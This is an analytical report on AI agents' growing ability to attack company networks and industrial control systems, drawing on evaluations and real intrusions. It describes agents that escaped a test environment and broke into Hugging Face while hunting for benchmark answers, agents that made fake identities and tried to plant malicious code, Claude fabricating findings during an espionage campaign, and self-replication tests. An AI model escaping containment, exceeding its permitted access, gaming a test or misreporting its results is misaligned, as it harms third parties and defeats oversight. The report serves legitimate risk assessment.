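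So the agents have become much better at breaking in but not noticeably better at hiding. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a company with staff on watch day and night many chances to notice the intrusion. A small utility with nobody on duty overnight might not discover it until it was over.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, in which the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the unintended internal access could explain some of the difference. Until an evaluator repeats the test with the error fixed and defenders responding, there is not enough evidence to claim that agents can defeat any well-secured company.

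The NCSC takes a similar position in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), although the title sounds more alarmed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report on the NCSC's response, quotes its warning against treating the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government-backed security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks. But it also says any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and asks organisations to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours.

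AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The description is fair for what the models can do with a given network, but it does not make up for the lack of defenders in the tests, because a larger budget would not necessarily make an agent harder to notice.

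### Flaws that nobody knew about

OpenAI rates both Astra models at "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, or find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating, but they are mostly evidence of the ability to devise and carry out new attacks. The ability to find zero-days needs separate evidence and may matter more, because an unknown flaw in a widely used program exposes every network that runs it.

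Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. This is a considerable achievement because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software in the world. Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found that the model could consistently discover and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets.

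OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the technology company noze, notes that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The model may have learned about the older flaws from material published since their discovery, or the recent flaws may be harder. Either way, the 39.0% is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar flaws. That score is still high enough to matter to an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

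Software makers provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, attributed the faster pace of finding and fixing flaws to AI. These counts are a useful check because they do not depend on AI companies' own tests. However, they include minor flaws, and they also reflect defenders' successes, since attackers can no longer exploit a fixed flaw on machines that install the update.

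In early November 2026, when Martin wrote, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but it found nothing new about the weaknesses these attackers exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Finding zero-days may therefore add little for most attackers while so many organisations leave known flaws unpatched, though it would matter more against a well-maintained target.

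### How far open-weight models lag behind

Safeguards can restrain a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but they are much less effective for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. For attackers who want to avoid safeguards altogether, the skill of the best open-weight models is therefore a better guide to what they could do than the skill of GPT-6.2 Astra.

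Open-weight models lag four to six months behind the leading models, according to AISI reporting cited by KBY Technologies. The NCSC therefore expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. A lag of four to six months behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in mid-November 2026, would end between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

The same lag represents a larger gap in skill when the leading models improve faster. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a model four months behind, and about 2.4 times as long as that of a model six months behind. Progress may have accelerated since February, judging by the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If so, the gap in skill is wider but takes no longer to close.

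Mythos Preview first succeeded on The Last Ones in April, so the lag implies that open-weight models became able to take over a small, weakly defended company network between August and October 2026. This is a projection from an average, and no published AISI test of an open-weight model on the range confirms it. The timing fits the NCSC's report of an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because the resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models, it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to open-weight models.

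The lag could also be longer for intrusions than for other work, because a run of many hours uses tens of millions of tokens and anyone running an open-weight model has to own or rent the hardware. But Zero Energy's median costs fell from $429 to $168 between one OpenAI model and the next, so expense is unlikely to hold attackers back for long.

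## From a breached network to a physical effect

AISI's office-network tests ended once an agent controlled its target. An attacker who wanted to stop a city's pumps would still have much of the work to do. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) divides an attack on an industrial site into two stages. In the first, the attacker breaks into the office network and finds a way from there into the OT. In the second, the attacker uses information gathered inside to design and carry out an attack on the equipment, which requires industrial engineering skills in addition to the hacking skills needed for the first stage.

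The difficulty of the second stage depends on the attacker's goal. Locking or erasing a plant's computers may take little more than network access, and may force the plant to stop. Damaging a particular machine, or keeping a process stopped once staff have begun to respond, takes far more preparation. The easier attacks therefore tend to be ones a site can recover from, by restoring its computers or switching to manual operation.

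### What the attacker has to know

Industrial security specialists call a nearly complete understanding of how a site works "process comprehension". If an attacker stopped the hilltop tank's pump, a second pump might start automatically, or the full tank might supply the town until a technician arrived. Someone planning lasting harm would have to know about both safeguards beforehand, and another town's tank might have neither.

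Cary and Cebul consider these differences between sites a natural barrier to repeating an attack. Two factories with the same owner, product and manufacturing process can still have very different control systems, because their floor plans, local regulations and equipment suppliers differ. The barrier is incomplete because much of the equipment comes from a few companies. Ten of them held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019. When attackers targeted a safety device at a Saudi plant in 2017, 18,000 other sites were using the same device, though the attackers would have had to modify their software for each new target.

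Learning about a site takes time and can expose the intruder. Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. In 2014 a program that collected information about industrial networks reportedly revealed its presence by accidentally triggering an emergency shutdown.

Even an attacker who understands the process has to get past the safety systems and act before staff can intervene. Some safety systems are connected to the network, and an intruder might interfere with them. Others, such as a pressure release valve on a pipeline, are purely mechanical. Nobody can reach these through a computer, so they limit the damage whether the attacker is a criminal, an intelligence service or an AI agent.

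### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

States, or groups that governments have linked to states, carried out the best-known attacks on physical equipment. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers aimed to understand the enrichment process fully, and they reportedly tested the program beforehand on many of the machines used in it. Centrifuges broke without apparent cause, and Iran had to replace them. The testing gave the attackers good reason to expect success, but few others could afford it, and a program fitted so closely to one plant would do little anywhere else.

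The attackers who struck Ukraine's power grid managed with less knowledge. Cary and Cebul identify them as a unit of Russian military intelligence. They caused a blackout of several hours in 2015 and returned in 2016 with information they had collected the first time. They still did not know the whole system, so they wrote software that could search for some of its targets by itself. Despite the extra year of preparation and a good deal of automation, the second attack caused only a short blackout in Kyiv, briefer than the first. It did no lasting damage, and its attempt to disrupt the grid's protective features failed.

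Triton, the 2017 attack on an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, was more alarming because it targeted the plant's safety system. A programming error by the attackers caused the system to enter its safe state and shut the plant down briefly, without damage. According to Cary and Cebul, the attackers would otherwise have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the attack.

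None of these four attacks is known to have killed anyone, but they are a poor guide to the worst that states could do, because states hold some of their access in reserve. Attempts have continued. SecurityBrief reports that Dragos, the industrial security firm, found one hacking group trying to affect operations at heat-and-power plants and renewable energy systems in Poland.

Well-funded teams with months to prepare a cyberattack have often achieved less than they planned. Programming errors and gaps in their knowledge caused some of these failures, and AI might help attackers avoid both.

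### Cooling Tower

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, models an attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced AISI's two ranges, describes it as a seven-step attack. The other range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, but for a long time Cooling Tower was harder to finish.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete it. Neither could GPT-5.5, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. Both models got stuck on the office-network steps that come before the control system, so their failures do not show that they lacked industrial skills. AISI cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology.

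AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. A model that reaches the industrial steps can therefore sometimes complete them, but how reliably is much less certain. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and a failed attempt might have ended either before the industrial steps or during them.

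The result is also several months old, and the earlier failures are weak evidence of what models can do now. The paper on the ranges compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower is small and undefended, and agents start with access to its network. It also has no operators monitoring it. In a real plant, an operator who noticed an unexplained temperature change could end the attack by switching to manual fallback.

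### Moving real equipment in a laboratory

A later test came closer to a real site. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on work by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, in an isolated OT laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

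This is the best evidence so far that an unfamiliar control system doesn't stop an agent. Moving the equipment was also a physical effect by the definition used here, and simulated networks cannot produce one. But the 16 minutes is not directly comparable to the seven months that some human attackers spent inside their targets, because they presumably spent much of that time learning how to cause a particular kind of harm at a working site without anyone noticing. Making a machine move is much easier than making it fail in a way that staff can't quickly fix.

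Booz Allen sells cyber defence and benefits when customers worry about attacks. Its results are still worth considering, but an evaluator with no financial interest in them should repeat the test.

### Plans that nobody carried out

Frenos, another security company, tested planning separately from execution in an October study described in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). It gave ten AI models, which it did not name, information about possible targets and asked each to work out the steps needed to reach a specific objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan.

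| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The wide spread is surprising because some of the weaker performers were supposed to be among the most capable models. Refusals could explain part of it, since commercial models decline some requests of this kind, but outsiders can't check without knowing which models Frenos used. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250. Chance could then easily explain the gap between 31.9% and 36.2%, but not the gap between either figure and 90%.

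The open-weight result may matter most, since safeguards do so little to restrain these models. At a success rate of 36.2%, three attempts would have about a 74% chance (1 − 0.638<sup>3</sup>) of producing at least one sound plan, if the attempts were independent. The attacker would still have to work out which plan was sound. Trying them all on a live network could alert the defenders or unintentionally disrupt the process, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic. Sabin notes that even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service.

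No model in the Frenos study carried out its plan. A sound plan can still fail because a valve sticks, a drawing is out of date or an operator happens to look at the right screen. The models also began with information that a real attacker would have had to collect, possibly over months. The 90% therefore measures how well the best models reason about an industrial target that has been described to them. That ability is important, but the score excludes much of the work that made the earlier attacks slow and expensive.

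Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result. Its main product simulates attacks on OT networks, according to a company announcement in CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. But the study may understate what the models could do. Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had used fairly simple supporting software and that better software could have given the models a greater advantage.

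Thomas expects agents to be particularly good at quietly studying a network after a break-in, because "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver, who heads industrial security at the firm Armadin, says agents can already gather and analyse a lot of information without necessarily setting off alerts. GPT-6 Astra did poorly on Irregular's evasion tests, which gives some reason to doubt that agents can stay undetected. But those tests did not cover OT networks, where monitoring may well be weaker.

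### Claude and the industrial controller

In September 2026 the security company Forescout published the results of a test on actual PLCs. Its researchers already had an attack that worked on one controller, and they used Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar controller from the same manufacturer. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version they tried, could crash the second controller but not take control of it. A stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded after the researchers told it what to focus on and steered it away from several dead ends. When Claude then tried to improve the attack, it left the controller unusable.

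ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. That is about $63 an hour, excluding the researchers' own time, which is slightly more than the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester. Any saving came from needing fewer hours of a rare kind of specialist.

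Forescout concluded that AI lowers the barrier for attackers but that significant hurdles remain to repeating the attack without expert guidance. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, likewise called the situation "not disastrous just yet". Both judgments were reasonable for Opus 4.6, the model Forescout used, but it was no longer the strongest available. Mythos Preview had already beaten it on The Last Ones, and later models have improved further. Attackers probably need less expert help now, though only repeating the test could show how much less.

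The ruined controller is evidence of both incompetence and danger. An attacker who wanted precise control would have lost that control and any chance of going unnoticed. But a PLC that no longer works can't run its pump, so staff have to replace it or work by hand. A clumsy agent could therefore cause an outage without understanding the process, even if nobody had ordered it to do harm.

### Whether expertise is still a barrier

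Many specialists believe that the shortage of people who understand both hacking and heavy machinery has done more than any security product to protect industrial sites. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this case using the security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary intrusions. In the few that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it.

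An intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The firm that handled the response attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. The intruder knew enough about refrigeration to predict what would destroy the compressors. By contrast, a program written to sabotage Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the parts meant to act on the equipment.

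Help Net Security attributes the whole difference between these two outcomes to knowledge of the machinery. The water program fits that explanation poorly, because bad programming stopped it. Language models are now very good at programming, so AI could remove this kind of obstacle even if it taught attackers nothing about water treatment. US agencies say that attackers use AI to write scripts aimed at industrial controllers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*.

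Others think AI has also made the engineering knowledge easier to get. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, a specialist named Thielemann worries that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so that "anyone determined enough" could learn how a control loop works. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, summarising Dragos's annual review for 2026, says that air gaps and the complexity of industrial sites once provided a thin layer of protection but no longer do.

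An intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is the main real-world example. The attacker was looking for data to steal and did not know that the network was connected to industrial equipment. Claude, which was doing much of the technical work, identified the connection as a valuable target. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw what lay behind it. Recognising that a device leads to a water plant is useful to an intruder, but it is far from knowing how to damage the plant. Help Net Security calls that second kind of knowledge scarce, so its argument that the model supplied what attackers had lacked goes too far.

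The opposing view is that every site is still different, and that no manual describes how a plant's engineers have connected, repaired and modified it over twenty years. Dragos's findings support this view more than the headlines about them suggest. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that several state-aligned groups spent part of 2025 mapping their targets' control loops, which included collecting configuration and alarm files. Another group scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025, according to SecurityBrief. These groups can read public manuals, so they would have had little reason to spend months collecting details from the sites if manuals were enough.

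The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. General engineering knowledge, such as how a refrigeration cycle works and what ruins a compressor, is in textbooks, and a language model can explain it to anyone. But an attacker also needs knowledge of the particular site, which has to come from the site itself. AI helps with this only once the attacker is inside, and collecting the information still involves activity that defenders might detect.

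In 2020 Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones. They were thinking of models that simulate a plant so attackers can rehearse, which would require data from inside that plant. This prediction now looks too reassuring, because language models also help people who can't program well or have never worked in a plant. But it still holds for the most precise attacks, which need data that unskilled attackers have usually been unable to get.

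Automation is also reducing the protection that differences between sites provide. Human attackers have had to study each new site largely from scratch, and few people can do it. The 2016 attack on Kyiv already automated part of this work, and in *frontier ai in ot defense*, Dragos dates the first reusable framework for attacking industrial systems to 2021. Booz Allen's results suggest that an AI agent can map an unfamiliar control network in minutes. Such an agent could study many sites at once, and its operator would pay for computing instead of months of expert labour. Differences between sites would then slow an attacker much less than they slowed the makers of Stuxnet.

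They would still make the results unpredictable. An agent that misunderstood a plant might only trigger an automatic shutdown, as happened in Saudi Arabia, or it might do damage that a more careful attacker would have avoided. None of the agents in these tests attacked a working plant with its safety systems running and experienced staff on duty, so the tests can't show which outcome would be more common.

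## Real intrusions by AI agents, with and without human orders

In real intrusions, agents operate on live networks whose owners may be watching, a condition most tests leave out. Since September 2025, investigators have described several intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. People directed some of them. In others, agents attacked third parties because they were trying to finish a test. The published accounts describe no physical effects. The evidence is uneven because many of the accounts come from companies that built the agent or sell protection against it.

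### Claude and the thirty targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group, which it believes has Chinese state backing, was using Claude to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The victims included technology companies and government agencies, but Anthropic does not say whether they included any chemical manufacturers. The report describes data theft but no interference with equipment.

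Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and later stepped in to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it, to approve the use of stolen logins to go further in, and to decide what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples was therefore roughly 1% to 14%.

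Working time is a poor measure of how much the people mattered. It leaves out the effort of building the software that coordinated the agents. Ten minutes spent on approval can also matter more than four hours of searching, because the intrusion would have stopped without that approval.

The operators also had to catch Claude's mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging 2025 models. The agents that solved Zero Energy a year later evidently made few errors they could not correct themselves.

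Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the victims and the authorities. The intrusions may have continued after the bans, because Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to the victims' systems to other teams, who could have carried on without Claude.

Outsiders have questioned how autonomous the campaign was. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* cites researchers who observed that the campaign still required significant human work. Anthropic's own description of the approval points supports them, so the disagreement is mostly about what "autonomous" should mean.

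A more serious weakness is that other people can't easily check the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other security teams can look for in their own records. The campaign itself is credible, because Anthropic could see what Claude was doing and companies don't usually gain from announcing that spies have used their product. But the figure of 80 to 90% rests on Anthropic's analysis alone, and Anthropic also used the episode to argue that defenders need Claude.

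### Mexican government data and Monterrey's water utility

Other firms have been able to check more of what happened in Mexico. The security company Gambit Security discovered the campaign and published a blog post on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. According to Live Science's summary of them, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, a small group used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into federal and state agencies. They took, among much else, 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the first figure must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

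ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports that attackers gave Claude more than 1,000 prompts in a campaign against at least ten government agencies from December 2025 to February 2026. Even if the campaign lasted all three months, they averaged at least 11 prompts a day, which is more human instruction than the word "autonomous" would suggest.

Trend Micro, another security company, had been tracking the same group separately and confirmed the match using the indicators of compromise in a later report on the campaign. It counts six government bodies that the group compromised between 27 December and 4 January, and the shorter period may explain why its number is lower than ThaiCERT's. Because two firms with their own evidence agree on the main facts, the Mexican campaign is better established than the one Anthropic disclosed.

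One of the targets was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Gambit brought in Dragos to examine this part of the campaign. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates the intrusion to January 2026.

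The attackers got into the utility's office network but, as far as Dragos could tell, never got through the connection that Claude had found to its industrial equipment. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, likewise describes a compromise of the office systems and an attempted breach of the industrial equipment. Headlines about Claude mapping a path or guiding hackers towards the controls are accurate, but readers can easily take them to mean that the hackers reached the controls.

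The Monterrey intrusion came closer to a water supply than any other publicly documented AI-assisted intrusion described here. The attackers, who were after data, did not appear to have much industrial expertise, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, which draws on Dragos's findings. A barrier stopped them, but one failed attempt is weak evidence of how well similar barriers would hold elsewhere, or against attackers targeting the pumps.

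Ordinary criminals use agents in much the same way. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that Russian-speaking operators of a ransomware scheme (locking victims' data and demanding payment) used the agent in a commercial coding tool against seven companies, and there too people chose the victims.

### What happened to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency

A July 2026 campaign seems at first to have come much closer to a catastrophic target. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that a team of AI agents compromised 85 government accounts, extracted more than 2,500 personnel records and "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, which suggests that the agents broke into the agency and all of the companies.

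The account comes from the Israeli security firm Dream, whose published words do not support the claim that the agents breached a nuclear regulator and seven energy companies. As CyberScoop quotes it, Dream said the attacker expanded the operation to the nuclear agency, the energy companies and some government suppliers, "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning means examining a network from outside for a possible way in. It often comes before a break-in, but it can also lead to nothing. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) likewise reports that the agents scanned the nuclear agency and, separately, that they stole records from the justice ministry.

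Scanning is also very common, so a scan of a nuclear agency would not have been unusual. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), in its monthly cybersecurity bulletin *資通安全網路月報*, counted 73,650 threat reports from government agencies that July. It classed 54% of them, or about 40,000, as information gathering, mainly by scanning, probing and deceiving staff.

In its bulletin, the ministry confirms that attackers used open-source AI agents against government websites, that a breach of a cloud service leaked data, and that the attackers exploited existing weaknesses in some sites. The bulletin does not mention a nuclear agency or energy companies. In a separate statement, the ministry said that it had begun issuing warnings on 20 July and that the affected agencies had dealt with the attacks.

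Other details depend on Dream's account. The firm says it reconstructed the campaign from nearly 1,400 files it found online, but it declined to share the files with Reuters. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the AI systems involved as "alleged".

The accounts also differ on how much of the work people did. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", and OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* reports that up to eight agents worked at once. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and help from agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher whom Blanchard and Satter interviewed, pointed out that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream also wrote that a system like this takes a lot of careful adjustment. These statements are compatible if people built the system and chose its target, and the agents then did most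 of the searching.

It is also unclear who was behind the attack. CyberScoop refers to suspected Chinese hackers, while OODA Loop describes a Chinese-language operator whom Dream did not link to any particular group. The ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas.

The campaign's use of open-source software may matter more for the future than its list of targets. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic could ban the accounts. If the agents in Taiwan ran on open-weight models, as CyberScoop's description suggests, no company could have done that. However, the bulletin names only the agent software, and such software can usually work with commercial models too.

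Even a successful break-in would have been unlikely to cause a nuclear disaster, because the safety agency regulates reactors but does not operate them, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. Taiwan's agencies reported 145 security incidents in July, including 62 from exercises. The total was 38% lower than a year earlier, although it can't include intrusions that nobody noticed.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

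That same month, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark they were trying to pass. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

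Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that got into Hugging Face also got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service. These reports describe unauthorised access but no damage to equipment.

*Weekly Wire 2* (Fortuna, 2026), a personal security blog, notes that Hugging Face's own team contained the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and that OpenAI needed about a week to make the connection. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model running on its own computers to help with the response. Models that people can run themselves make it harder to restrain attackers, but in this case one helped a defender.

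On 27 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents then, but its staff misjudged what they were seeing. This weakens the case for calling the episode a pure loss of control, if that means operators being unable to stop an agent promptly. By the time of the break-in, OpenAI did not know that the agents needed to be stopped.

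This is the best documented of the cases. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a technical report, and OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside one at 91. But OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, so the investigators were not asked to examine the decision on 27 June, when OpenAI might most easily have prevented the attack.

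The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*, a newsletter covering both reports, warns that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a "superweapon" comparable with nuclear weapons. The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this warning. It shows that agents can attack a real company without orders, and that the company running them may not realise it for days. It doesn't show that they can cause a physical effect. These agents had no reason to try, because they were looking for answers that Hugging Face might have and a water utility would not.

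That could change with the task. An agent working on an exercise about industrial controls might mistake a real plant for part of the exercise, or decide that a real plant held something it needed. The AISI tests show that confusion about what belongs to an exercise is realistic.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The incident at AISI in late July was smaller. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The CyberWire, and their actions included creating fake identities and trying to get malicious code into a public software project. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* describes the actions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as much more complex than the others.

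In all the runs, the agents were trying to solve one of two exercises. AISI, quoted in Willison (2026), says that none of the attempts against outsiders succeeded, and it knows of no resulting harm.

According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, AISI's security team discovered the activity when it noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Discovery took up to three days, and containment took about an hour.

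Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. At that rate, a laboratory that ran the same kind of test fifty times would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.918<sup>50</sup>) of at least one such run. The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the misuse filters, allowed internet access and given some agents misleading instructions. But AI developers run many tests, and some tests need these conditions to measure what a model can do.

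The count comes from AISI, which caused the incident and investigated it. AISI had little to gain from publishing an embarrassing number, but others have mostly repeated its findings and have not checked them independently.

### Other agents without orders

Agents have reached beyond tests at other companies as well as at OpenAI and AISI. *AI giants probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which nuclear-news posted in October 2026, reposts a summary of an Axios report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed cases in which their models gained access to real systems during tests. The title of the Risky Bulletin article also names Meta.

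The most important similarity between Anthropic's disclosures and OpenAI's is that models that were supposed to be taking a test ended up on somebody else's systems. But third-hand summaries are weak evidence of how serious any one case was. The best-documented actions that Anthropic's models took against outsiders without orders are still the failed attempts that AISI reported.

The "tens of thousands" in the headline comes from unnamed sources and covers any action that outside experts consider problematic, including attempts to avoid monitoring as well as hijacked websites. Some of these actions took place in exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour. The number of actual break-ins must be smaller, and could be far smaller. But some of the harm was real. OpenAI said that its agents had posted online 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded.

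Researchers outside the AI companies have found further cases in public records of web traffic. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified two hacking attempts that appear to have come from AI agents, one against a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and the other against Canada's national library and archives. The researchers call both attempts rudimentary, and both failed. The agents seem to have been trying to get data that was already public.

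The same agents, or similar ones, also probed websites of the White House, the Department of War, the US disease control agency and several states, often using them in unintended ways and sometimes breaking the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained private information, and nothing in the records suggests a physical effect. They inferred from the traffic that AI agents were responsible, so this evidence is weaker than a developer's own logs, but it doesn't depend on a developer choosing to disclose anything.

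The American targets included a military department and an agency that works on dangerous diseases, but the agents were looking for published information, and public websites are usually separate from the systems that run weapons or laboratories. As in the Taiwanese case, the targets' names make the incidents sound more serious than they were.

None of the attackers in this section is known to have set out to cause a physical effect. The spies and thieves wanted data, and the agents acting without orders were looking for answers or public information. The lack of physical effects is therefore only weak evidence that agents could not cause them. Monterrey is a partial exception, because the attackers there tried to reach the operational technology (OT) and failed.

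### Agents and worms that copy themselves

In every case where investigators could find the agents, somebody could shut them down. That would be harder if an agent had copied itself to computers elsewhere, the possibility that most worries Dubber and Lazar. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested a simple form of self-copying in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They instructed agents built on two open-weight models to create separate, working copies of themselves. One agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%.

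Those agents worked on computers that the researchers controlled, and nobody tried to stop them. An agent loose on the internet would also have to find powerful hardware, keep its copies running and avoid detection. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at AISI tested many of these abilities separately in *RepliBench*, a set of tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models they tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true of only nine groups.

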